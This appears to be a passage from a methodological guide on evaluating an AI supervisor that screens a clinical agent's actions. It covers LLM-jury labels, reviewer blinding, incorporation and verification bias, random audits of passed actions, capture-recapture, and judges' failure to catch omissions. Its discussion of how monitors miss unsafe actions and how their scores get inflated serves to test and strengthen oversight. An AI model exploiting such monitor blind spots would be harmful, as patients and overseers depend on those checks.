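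*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for LLM juries. Stanford physicians chose three facts that each patient's discharge summary had to contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up visit. Ten LLMs then voted on whether an AI-written summary included each fact. The researchers compared those votes with the majority vote of seven physicians on 60 summaries of 30 patients' stays.

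For summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians was 0.81, while a single physician's average kappa with the other six was 0.67. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's advantage over a single physician was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.15. The researchers allowed a margin of 0.10 and concluded that the jury was no worse than one physician in either case, although the lower end of the DeepSeek-R1 interval falls slightly outside that margin.

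In this design, physicians had already made the difficult judgment about which facts mattered. The jury only had to look for those facts, and it could not detect that an important one was missing from the physicians' list. A supervisor test involves both finding facts and making clinical judgments. A jury could probably tell whether the agent's trajectory contains a recent potassium result. But deciding whether it was reasonable to raise this man's spironolactone dose is much closer to the judgment that the physicians made themselves.

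Pakull and colleagues asked LLM judges to find errors without giving them a list. Two oncologists at a German university hospital had marked errors in 710 sections of AI-written letters that explained cancer findings to patients. The most sensitive of six open-weight models missed 10% of the major and critical errors (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. The worst combination of model and instructions missed 87%. A majority vote of three models gave no measurable gain over single judges.

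The oncologists' labels may have contributed to those misses. The researchers counted a section as containing an error if either oncologist had marked one, which can make a good checker look worse, as the table of labeling rules shows. But this rule is unlikely to account for an 87% miss rate.

A jury's benefit depends on its members making different mistakes. If three models each miss 10% of errors independently, their majority vote misses 2.8%, but if they all miss the same errors, the vote still misses 10%.

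Other studies also suggest that harm is harder for models to judge than facts are. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experts rated each of 1,080 AI answers to patients' questions. On average, five LLM judges matched the experts' label 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 70% on the extent of possible harm and 68% on missing content. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports that adding an LLM judge to a group of rheumatologists improved percent agreement on every measure except safety, where it fell by 8%. That study had only ten cases. Shen, Zhang and Liu, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, concluded that their AI judges were too inconsistent and too far from the experts' ratings to decide questions of clinical safety.

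*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* studied chatbots for rheumatology patients and found that an LLM's agreement with physicians was substantial on safety but weak on whether answers followed guidelines. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians and an LLM judge used the same detailed rubric to rate simulated conversations about suicide risk. The clinicians' inter-rater reliability was 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus in most cases.

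Clinicians sometimes disagree too much for one clinician's rating to serve as a reliable reference label. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports a correlation of 0.49 between an LLM judge and 27 clinicians who rated chatbot conversations about mental health, but two clinicians rating the same conversations agreed even less. In such cases, the LLM judge may be no worse than a single clinician, but its labels aren't dependable either.

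The evidence supports using a jury to check concrete facts that clinicians have specified. Pakull and colleagues also think LLM judges could help choose cases for clinicians to read and, if researchers report the judges' known biases, rank versions of a system during development. They advise against using the judges unsupervised, so a hospital should have clinicians assign the final label for potential severe harm.

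A hospital that wants to use a jury has to check it against its own clinicians, and a high overall agreement rate won't be enough. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked an LLM evaluator of diagnoses on 200 cases and agreed with it in 96.5%. That was a reasonable check for diagnoses, but 200 randomly chosen actions from the invented hospital would include only about four unsafe ones, too few to estimate how often the jury misses them.

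Using a jury to choose which cases clinicians read can also inflate the supervisor's score. Suppose the jury misses 20 of the 200 unsafe actions, and the clinicians read only the cases it flags and label them perfectly. The 20 missed actions are then counted as safe in the test. If the supervisor runs on a similar model and misses the same 20 and 20 others, its measured sensitivity is 160 of 180, or 89%, while its true sensitivity is 160 of 200, or 80%. The hospital can reduce this risk by using different models for the jury and the supervisor, and by having clinicians read a random sample of the actions that the jury did not flag.

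## Keeping reviewers independent of the supervisor and its developer

Well-trained clinicians with a clear criterion can still produce labels that favor the supervisor if they see its verdict before giving their own, if its verdict counts toward the reference label, or if they answer to the company that built it.

### Reviewers who see the supervisor's verdict

Suppose the case file for the spironolactone order includes the supervisor's comment that kidney function is stable and the order can proceed. A cardiologist who reads the comment first is less likely to check the date of the last potassium result. If the comment were a warning, she would search the record harder and might find a reason to object to a safe order. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias. In both cases her label is more likely to match the supervisor's verdict, so the evaluation undercounts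 missed failures and false alarms.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions can change people's labels. They had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community discussions and showed some of them GPT-4's suggestions, which didn't save the workers time. They then scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

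Choosing themes is subjective, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but experience protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The advice was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40, so the effect might be smaller or larger in practice.

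If otherwise accurate reviewers at the invented hospital adopted the supervisor's verdict in half the cases where they would have disagreed with it, they would label 20 of the supervisor's 40 missed failures safe and 147 of its 294 false alarms unsafe. The supervisor's measured sensitivity would be 94% instead of 80%, and its measured precision would be 68% instead of 35%.

Reviewers should not see the supervisor's verdict or its reasoning until the label is final. Showing them the reasoning earlier so that they can check it is no substitute for hiding it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

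### Verdicts that become part of the label

Incorporation bias occurs when the test under evaluation helps determine the reference label, and it inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A hospital can introduce this bias by accident. For example, it might count an order as unsafe because a pharmacist canceled it, when the pharmacist canceled it because the supervisor had flagged it.

It also happens when the supervisor breaks ties. The two clinicians in the earlier example disagreed about 8 of 200 actions. If the supervisor casts the deciding vote, it is automatically counted as right about all 8. With clinicians as accurate as those in the table of labeling rules, the supervisor's apparent sensitivity is 83% when it casts the third vote and 79% when a third clinician does.

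Sending only flagged actions to a second clinician also makes the review depend on the supervisor, though less obviously. FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests warns against using the new test's result to decide whether a case gets a further comparison.

An LLM jury may repeat the supervisor's judgments if the two use related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies self-preference among medical LLM judges by holding an answer fixed and changing only the judge. Its blinded physician review is incomplete, so it doesn't establish which judges agree most closely with clinicians. Only two of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) tested whether a judge favored its own output.

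Cases should be labeled exactly as they would be if the supervisor didn't exist. Its verdicts should not influence who reads a case, how many people read it, or who settles a disagreement.

### Reviewers who answer to the developer

A reviewer employed by the developer has a reason to favor the supervisor, but she can't do so on a particular case unless she knows or can guess its verdict. Blinding her to the verdict therefore removes the most direct way to favor it. She may still know what kinds of errors the supervisor tends to make. If everyone at the company knows that it often overlooks missing follow-up tests, for example, she may be inclined to label those omissions as minor, which would hide failures the supervisor missed.

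*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, discloses that its only clinician rater had a strong conflict of interest. The rater was a physician author who had designed the instruments and knew the study's claims before starting.

The developer can also influence the labels before anyone reads a case, by wording the criterion, choosing lenient reviewers or dropping "unclear" cases. Someone else should therefore recruit the reviewers and pay them the same whatever the result, and the developer should have no vote on labels or exclusions. Reviewers should declare any shares or consulting fees. A hospital that has already bought the supervisor also has an interest in a good result.

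### A blinding procedure

The following procedure needs a coordinator who labels nothing.

1. The coordinator removes the supervisor's verdict and reasoning, the names of the models, and the study arm, meaning whether the case came from care with or without the supervisor. She ends the trajectory at the moment the agent submitted the action, because a later request for revision would reveal the flag.
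2. She mixes flagged and passed actions in a random order, different for each reviewer, and doesn't say how many there are of each.
3. Each reviewer submits a verdict, and the software locks it before any discussion.
4. About 20 actions appear a second time, a few weeks later, to show whether the reviewer is consistent.
5. At the end, each reviewer guesses which actions the supervisor flagged. A reviewer who considers an order dangerous will naturally guess that it was flagged, so the useful figure is how well reviewers guess among the actions they labeled safe. If they do much better than chance, the files are probably giving the verdict away.

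*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used similar blinding to check an LLM judge. Three physicians saw only the case and the response, not the model's name, the experimental condition or the verdicts of the study's two judges. The researchers also assembled an extra set with a high proportion of positive cases without looking at the judges' verdicts.

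Blinded reviewers should still see the patient's clinical details. *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using '-Omics' Technologies* describes a study of a test to identify where a cancer began, in which the people interpreting the test didn't know the patient's sex or the tumor's pathology, both of which clinicians would have known in practice.

Reviewers will still be able to infer some of what is hidden from them. They will usually recognize an AI's writing, and those who work at the hospital may remember the patient. In live care, a block by the supervisor often leaves a trace in the record, such as a drug given six hours late. Anyone judging whether the supervisor flagged an order for the right reason has to read that reason, so this should be a separate task, done after the safety label is locked.

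*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* makes a useful distinction in its reporting, calling the clinician's answer a "measurement" if the machine's verdict was hidden and an "endorsement" if the clinician had to see it.

### The Sentinel study

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested Sentinel, a triage agent built by AnsibleHealth, which monitors chronically ill patients at home. Sentinel grades each reading of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight as an emergency, urgent, to be monitored, or not an issue. It does not supervise another AI, but the study helps in examining independence because its first review was blinded and its second was not.

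Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded 500 readings from 340 patients, with three reviewers for each reading. The reviewers couldn't see each other's grades or any automated decision. Each reviewer also regraded 20 readings and was consistent on 11 to 19 of them.

The reference label was the majority grade. The researchers excluded 33 cases in which all three reviewers chose different grades, leaving 467. Sentinel identified 23 of 24 emergencies. When the researchers grouped emergency and urgent readings as "actionable", Sentinel identified 92 of 104 and correctly classified 311 of the other 363 as not actionable, a specificity of 85.7%.

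Comparing Sentinel with individual clinicians raised a form of incorporation bias, because each clinician's grade had helped form the majority and Sentinel's had not. In a leave-one-out comparison, the researchers set aside one clinician's grades and used the other two reviewers as the reference wherever those two agreed. They scored both the clinician and Sentinel against that pair, then repeated the process for the other five clinicians. Between 36% and 46% of each clinician's readings dropped out because the other two reviewers disagreed.

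Over the six comparisons, the clinicians identified 24 of 40 emergencies (60%) and Sentinel identified 39 (97.5%). Some emergencies are counted more than once in the 40. A reading that all three reviewers called an emergency counts three times, once for each reviewer set aside, and a reading that only two called an emergency counts once, when the third is set aside. The totals imply 8 unanimous emergencies and 16 split ones, the same 24 readings as before.

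The comparison is fairer than scoring clinicians against their own votes, but it doesn't show that Sentinel has better judgment. Sentinel called 56 of the 467 readings emergencies, more than twice as many as the majority did, and calling more emergencies makes it easier to catch the real ones. It graded readings too high more often than four of the six clinicians did. The clinicians worked from a prepared summary and took a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the reviewer, while Sentinel searched the record for about a minute and a half. According to the abstract, Sentinel also beat every clinician at finding actionable readings, but one nurse practitioner found 20 of 21 and Sentinel found 19.

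### A second review in one direction

Sentinel graded 105 readings higher than the majority did (over-triage) and 38 lower (under-triage). Two physicians then regraded the 17 over-triaged readings that Sentinel had placed at least two levels too high. The abstract says that all the over-triage cases had independent clinical adjudication, but no physician regraded the other 88. Two language models sorted all 105 by clinical pattern, and one of them was the model Sentinel runs on.

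The first physician gave a grade at least as high as Sentinel's in 7 of the 17 cases, and the second did so in 11. If grades between the majority's and Sentinel's also count as support, the first physician supported Sentinel in 15 cases and the second in 16. After discussing the cases, the two physicians fully upheld Sentinel in 11 and partly upheld it in the other 6.

Both physicians had read Sentinel's reasoning and the original grades. Neither rated any of the 17 as "not an issue", although the original majority had given 9 of them that rating. The first reviewers may have missed something, or Sentinel's reasoning may have swayed the second pair, and the study design can't separate these explanations.

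Kim and colleagues report no second review of the 38 under-triage cases. Applying the same rule in both directions would have taken very little work, because only 19 of the 467 readings were off by two levels or more, and 2 of those were under-triage.

The physicians reviewed only readings that Sentinel had escalated from non-actionable to actionable, so all 17 were among its 52 false alarms. If the 11 that they fully upheld were relabeled, the false alarms would fall to 41 and specificity would rise to 88.4%. Sentinel's count of 12 missed actionable readings couldn't rise or fall, because the physicians never looked at a reading it had graded as non-actionable. The researchers were right to leave their main results unchanged, but they also concluded that none of the 17 escalations was a genuine error.

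The six original reviewers are all authors of the study, and all eleven authors list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. The company funded the work. Its founder and chief executive declared a conflict of interest, and the other authors declared none. The study calls the second pair of physicians independent but doesn't say who employed them.

These ties matter less in the first review, where nobody knew Sentinel's grades. They might have worked against Sentinel there. Any reading that a reviewer graded urgent or emergency went to the company's clinical team, so a high grade made work for the reviewer's colleagues. The ties matter more in the second review because the physicians knew which answer favored the product.

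### Why re-reading every disagreement is still not enough

Reviewing disagreements in both directions would be better but still not sufficient, as an example in FDA's guidance shows. In the example, 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one, and the tests disagree about 9 of them. A definitive test then shows that the new test was right about 8 of the 9.

| | Against the older test | After correcting only the disagreements | With the definitive test on everyone |
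|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with the condition whom the new test found | 40 of 44 (91%) | 45 of 46 (98%) | 44 of 51 (86%) |
| People without the condition whom the new test called positive | 5 of 176 | 0 of 174 | 1 of 169 |

The correction makes the new test look better than it is, mainly because both tests had missed the same six people. Nobody rechecked those six people because the tests agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise apparent agreement but never lower it. If researchers settled the 9 disagreements by flipping a coin, apparent agreement would still rise from 96% to about 98% on average.

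*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that methodologists typically advise against this practice. Investigating disagreements is still worthwhile if the original figures are kept. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, the researchers retested samples on which two methods disagreed and published the results, but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

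### A fair second review

A fair second review covers disagreements in both directions and a random sample of agreements. The coordinator mixes these cases together and hides the first labels and the supervisor's verdicts, so the second reviewers can't tell which cases were disputed.

The sample of agreements is essential when the supervisor and the clinicians make the same mistakes. In the extreme example from the discussion of wrong labels, the hospital's supervisor appears to catch 258 of 278 unsafe actions, or 93%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. Re-reading all 216 actions on which it disagrees with the clinicians would leave the 93% estimate unchanged, because the clinicians were right about every one.

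The errors are in the cases where the supervisor and the clinicians agree. Of the 258 actions that the supervisor flagged and the clinicians labeled unsafe, 98 are actually safe, so a random sample of 50 would include about 19 mistakes, which would be hard to overlook. Shared misses are much harder to find. Only 20 of the 9,526 actions that both accepted are unsafe, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one.

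With the same weighting as for an enriched test set, each of the 50 re-read flags would count as about five flags. The review would cover 766 actions and take one clinician about 90 hours, compared with about 1,200 hours for labeling all 10,000.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good score, which is the strongest argument for using them. A hospital choosing between two vendors can also have the same outside team test both. ADVOCATE has an external evaluator for its agents.

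Outside review costs more because the hospital has to pay for clinicians' time, arrange legal access to patient records, and repeat the process when the supervisor changes. Hiring an outside firm also doesn't guarantee independence, since a firm that the developer chooses and pays will want to be hired again.

Outsiders also know less about local practice. Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory automatically books a repeat potassium test after every spironolactone increase, but the booking doesn't appear in the trajectory. A local cardiologist would know about the booking, but one from another city would label the safe order unsafe. The evaluation would then count the supervisor's correct pass as a missed failure.

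But local reviewers may see a bad habit as normal, such as raising doses without checking potassium, and an outsider is more likely to object.

For most hospitals, a mix of local and outside reviewers is probably best. Local clinicians with no ties to the developer can assign the first labels, and outside clinicians can do the smaller second review. A local pharmacist who has not seen the verdicts can answer their factual questions about hospital policy. Someone outside both the hospital and the developer should hold the file that links case numbers to the supervisor's verdicts, and should calculate the results. If the budget covers only one outside task, the hospital should choose this one, because it costs little and keeps reviewers from looking up a verdict.

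## Estimating how many unsafe actions the supervisor misses

Clinicians already read flagged actions because they have to respond to them, but they have no particular reason to open the ones the supervisor passed. In the hypothetical hospital, they read the 454 flagged actions and leave the 9,546 passed ones unread, including all 40 failures the supervisor missed.

Clinicians who review only the flagged cases can count the 160 unsafe actions the supervisor caught, but not the ones it missed. Sensitivity is the number caught divided by the number caught plus the number missed, so it can't be calculated from the flags alone. It would be 100% if there were no misses and 20% if there were 640, and the clinicians would see the same 454 flagged cases either way.

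*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no calculation can put a useful upper limit on the number of misses using labels from flagged items alone. The paper is about filters that choose documents for review, but the same argument applies here. Suppose two hospitals have identical flagged actions, but every passed action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. A method that uses labels only from flagged actions must give both hospitals the same upper limit on misses. To be correct for both, that limit has to be 9,546, the total number of passed actions.

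A low flag rate could mean that the agent is safe or that the supervisor catches few problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a non-medical case, an LLM judge of customer transaction agents that caught only about 20% of problems. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity, and if it flagged none, the true rate could be almost anything.

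### Verification bias

Some hospitals will have labels for a few of the actions the supervisor passed, perhaps because a patient complained or a pharmacist happened to review them. Calculating sensitivity from these and the flagged cases together produces verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which cases get checked.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

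But each group needs scaling up to its full size. At the same rates, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore found 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. This correction assumes that, within each group, the patients who had biopsies resemble those who didn't. The passed actions that a hospital learns about through complaints probably don't resemble the rest.

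The corrected figure also depends on very few cases. The corrected sensitivity would have been 87% if 1 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, and 77% if 2 had. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

### A random audit of the passed actions

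Clinicians can estimate how many unsafe actions the supervisor misses by reading a random sample of the actions it passed. For example, the hospital might draw 600 of the 9,546 passed actions, mix them with flagged ones so that reviewers can't tell which are which, and find that 3 of the 600 are unsafe.

That is 0.5%, which scales up to about 48 misses. Sensitivity is then

160 / (160 + 48) = 77%

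This assumes that clinicians read all 454 flags, so the 160 flagged unsafe actions are an exact count. If they had read only some of the flags, the 160 would also be an estimate, and the interval below would be too narrow.

| | Unsafe share of passed actions | Misses among 9,546 | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower 95% limit on misses | 0.10% | 10 | 94% |
| Best estimate | 0.50% | 48 | 77% |
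| Upper 95% limit on misses | 1.45% | 139 | 54% |

The interval contains the true figures, 40 misses and an 80% catch rate, but it is so wide that a buyer could not tell whether the supervisor catches 54% of unsafe actions or 94%. The limits come from the exact binomial method, which suits small counts better than the usual "plus or minus" formula. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar estimate for cancer recurrences and narrows the interval to allow for the share of the population sampled. Here the sample is only 6% of the passed actions, so that adjustment would narrow the interval by about 3%.

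The example plan allows the supervisor to miss at most 25% of unsafe actions. The audit's estimate is 23%, but the interval runs from 6% to 46%, so the hospital can't conclude that the supervisor meets the limit. If the true number of misses is 40, clinicians would have to read about half of the passed actions to bring the top of the interval below 25%.

Labeling errors distort this estimate more than almost any other in the evaluation. If a single clinician mislabels 1% of safe actions as unsafe, about 6 of the 600 readings will be wrongly counted as misses, twice the number of real misses. The estimated number of misses would rise to about 143, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 53%. Having two clinicians read all 600 actions and a third settle their disagreements removes most of these errors. At seven minutes a reading, this takes about 150 hours.

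The hospital also has to choose the sample size and the stopping rule before anyone reviews a case. As with any test set, if the developer uses the 3 misses to improve the supervisor, the new version needs a new audit.

A sample of actions can't include actions the agent never proposed, so the audit also needs a random sample of checkpoints, with its denominator reported separately.

### When the audit finds nothing

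If the clinicians had found no unsafe actions among the 600, the estimate would be zero misses and 100% sensitivity, which isn't credible. The rule of three gives a more sensible limit. If an event doesn't occur in *n* randomly chosen cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is almost exactly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using this rule for samples larger than 30, instead of statements such as "no serious adverse effects were seen".

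If an audit of 600 passed actions finds no misses, the limit is 0.5%, or about 48 misses among the 9,546 passed actions. Sensitivity could therefore still be as low as 77%. The rule gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided interval like the one in the table would go up to about 3.7/*n*, or 58 misses.

The limit on severe misses is much harder to check this way. The supervisor flagged 45 severe unsafe actions, and the plan allows it to miss at most 2% of all severe ones, so even one miss would exceed the limit (1 of 46 is 2.2%). To be 95% sure that it missed none, clinicians would have to read 95% of the passed actions, or about 9,070.

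Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that every audit, not only the simple one, has to read on the order of *N*/*m* items to rule out *m* or more misses in a pool of *N*, even if it chooses each item based on the ones before. Doing better requires knowing something about where the misses are or using other test cases.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

Hospitals usually know something about where missed failures are more likely, such as in an order that changes a heart drug rather than in an appointment reminder. Suppose 1,000 of the passed actions start, stop or change a drug, and 36 of the 40 misses are among them. The hospital reads 300 of these actions and 300 of the other 8,546. It finds 11 unsafe drug orders in the first 300 and nothing unsafe in the other 300.

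Treating the 600 as one random sample would give 11/600 × 9,546, or 175 misses. This is far too many because drug orders make up a much larger share of the sample than of the pool. As in an enriched test set, each case has to count for the number of actions it represents. A drug order had a 30% chance of selection, so it counts as about 3.3 orders (1,000/300), while each of the others counts as 28.5 (8,546/300). This gives an estimate of 11 × 1,000/300, or about 37 misses, and a sensitivity of 81%. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) also weights missed cases by dividing them by their probability of selection.

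This audit estimates misses among drug orders much more precisely than a random audit of 600 actions would. Its interval for them is about 18 to 65, whereas the random audit would have included about 63 drug orders and probably found two misses. Its estimate of the total is only slightly more precise. One unsafe action among the 300 low-risk readings would have added 28 to that estimate, and by the rule of three the low-risk group could still contain as many as 85 misses. The upper limit on all misses is therefore not much below the random audit's 139.

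The method works best when the low-risk group is defined to include only actions that couldn't cause severe harm, such as reminders about parking. Every severe miss must then be among the 1,000 drug orders. Clinicians could read all of these orders in about 120 hours and count the severe misses at this hospital instead of estimating them.

### Comparing two ways of finding errors

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete counts. Ecologists developed it to count wildlife. If they mark 100 fish and a later catch of 50 includes 10 marked ones, they have probably marked about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the total is about 500.

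For a supervisor in shadow mode, the second count could come from a pharmacist who reviews orders without seeing the flags. Suppose the pharmacist finds 50 unsafe actions and the supervisor had flagged 40 of them. The supervisor's estimated sensitivity is 40 of 50, or 80%, and the estimated total is 160 × 50/40 = 200. With small numbers, Chapman's version of the formula is less biased:

total = [(found by first + 1) × (found by second + 1)] / (found by both + 1) − 1

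It gives 199 here. The interval formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two systems for reporting the infection, would put sensitivity between about 72% and 91%. That range looks much more precise than the random audit's 54% to 94%.

But the calculation assumes that the pharmacist is as likely to find an unsafe action that the supervisor missed as one that it flagged. Suppose the pharmacist and the supervisor both find wrong doses easily and overlook missing follow-up tests. The pharmacist might then find the same 40 flagged actions but only 2 of the supervisor's 40 misses. The supervisor would appear to have caught 40 of 42, or 95%, and the interval would start at about 90%. The interval would exclude the true figure of 80%, and evaluators couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

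The error can also go in the other direction. In live use, the supervisor may block unsafe orders before the pharmacist sees them, which makes the overlap too small and the supervisor look worse than it is. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes both kinds of bias and notes that researchers can't test the independence assumption directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, recommends at least three sources so that researchers can assess the dependence between two of them. Using three language models as the sources wouldn't help if they all had the same blind spot.

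The two methods must also look for the same thing. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five methods, including reports by doctors and pharmacists, a patient survey and a review of random records. Together the methods found 68 events, but no two methods found the same one. The basic formula divides by the number of events that both methods found, which is zero for any pair of these methods.

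Incident reports are a particularly weak second source. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, a hospital cohort captured 75% of the estimated cases and the French reporting database captured 6.1%. At that rate, incident reports would capture two or three of the invented hospital's 40 missed failures. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic search of records found adverse drug events at 37 times the rate of voluntary reports.

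A random audit is a form of capture-recapture. As Doerfler and colleagues point out, a random sample is independent of the other source by design, however unrepresentative that source is. I'd therefore use capture-recapture without a random sample only as a low-effort cross-check on the audit. Even with random selection, the audit will also underestimate the misses if the clinicians who read the sample overlook the same omissions as the supervisor.

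### Choosing unsafe cases without the supervisor's verdict

Evaluators can also collect actions known to be unsafe and count how many the supervisor flags. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 confirmed cases would be enough to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. When unsafe actions are rare, finding 100 of them is the harder part. In the invented hospital, clinicians would have to label about 5,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many.

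So evaluators look where unsafe actions are likely, which is acceptable as long as they don't use the supervisor's verdict to choose where to look. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, a preprint from July 2026, shows how this works and how uncertain the results can be. The study tested LLM judges, not supervisors. Four models answered clinical questions, many with important details removed, and the judges decided whether each answer was unsafe because it was more definite than the evidence justified. The study compared a standard prompt with one that instructed the models to list the evidence they had and lacked before answering.

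The new prompt cut the share of unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, according to the first judge's grades. Grades from another company's judge also showed a reduction, but of 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. Of 3,534 answers that both judges graded, 1,147 were rated unsafe by the first judge alone and 15 by the second alone.

Physicians mostly sided with the second judge. In a set of 120 answers, the first judge called 44% unsafe, while a majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe. In another set, the two physicians whose ratings the study kept reviewed 46 answers on which the judges had disagreed and called all of them safe.

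The first judge clearly labeled too many answers unsafe, but the study couldn't estimate how many unsafe answers it missed, because the sets were built around that judge's labels and contained too few answers that physicians considered unsafe. The study therefore added 72 answers, chosen only by how the question had been degraded and which prompt the model had received. Three physicians rated them without seeing any judge's verdict, and 66 were complete enough to judge.

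| Physicians' standard for "unsafe" | Unsafe answers | Flagged by the first judge | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of the three | 6 | 6 | 100% (61% to 100%) |
| Any one of the three | 8 | 7 | 88% (53% to 98%) |

The judge also flagged 27 of the 60 answers that the majority considered safe, a specificity of 55%. A judge that flagged answers at random at that rate would catch all six unsafe ones less than 1% of the time, so this judge was detecting a real difference between safe and unsafe answers. But its true sensitivity could be 61% rather than the observed 100%, so the result doesn't justify leaving the answers it passes unread.

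Seven of the eight unsafe answers also came from a prompt that told the model to commit to a diagnosis. These answers may be unusually blatant, so the judge could do worse on subtler ones. The study's only author founded the company that funded it, although the company has no ties to the models' makers.

### Omissions are easier to miss

*First, do NOHARM* found that omissions made up most of the severe errors in medical AI advice, so a supervisor that overlooks them would miss much of the harm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether LLM judges notice omissions in clinical notes that AI wrote from recorded consultations. These judges weren't supervisors, but a supervisor also has to notice what is missing.

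The researchers made pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single planted error. In 293 pairs they removed a fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, and in 202 they added or altered something. They then measured how often a judge scored the faulty note lower than the clean one, counting ties as half, so a judge that guessed would score 0.50.

Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When a judge was given one note at a time, as a supervisor would be, the best of the designs that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes. Telling judges to check for completeness made some flag more than 40% of notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of clean notes.

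When a note omits a fact, the judge has no statement to compare with the transcript, as it would with a false statement. Results were better when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that did this in a single call, with extra room for reasoning, caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of clean notes. A longer process with separate steps caught 24.6% and flagged 2.7% of clean notes, and its flags named the missing fact.

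How much the better detector caught depended on what was left in the note.

| What remained of the removed fact | Notes | Flagged by the single-call version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 150 | 80 (53%) |
| A fragment | 86 | 24 (28%) |
| A restatement elsewhere in the note | 57 | 4 (7%) |

The result in the last row is less serious than it looks because a careful reader could still find the fact. The detector also caught a higher share of critical omissions (89 of 151, or 59%) than of less serious ones (19 of 142, or 13%).

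The difficulty with catching omissions may be specific to machines. In another study the researchers cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is loose.

The omissions were planted, and no outside clinician confirmed that each one was a documentation failure. The main results come from one family of judge models, although a second family showed the same gap. Among 261 real notes from commercial products, the single-call version flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared, so its threshold didn't carry over to real notes. The researchers also run one of the tested judges in their own evaluation service.

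Ghafouri's judges did much better on skipped laboratory checks, probably because they could look for a particular step in the trajectory. A supervisor can do the same if it is given specific questions that can be answered from the record, such as "Is there a potassium result from the past 14 days?" and "Is a repeat test booked within 7 days?", rather than "Is anything missing from this order?" Clinicians who audit the actions the supervisor passed should work from the same kind of specific questions.

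### Misses by severity and type of error

A single sensitivity figure hides these differences. Suppose the invented hospital had labeled all 10,000 actions and could sort its 40 misses.

| Type of error | Severe (F to I) missed | Category E missed | All missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Omissions | 4 of 20 | 24 of 60 | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Other errors | 1 of 30 | 11 of 90 | 12 of 120 (10%) |
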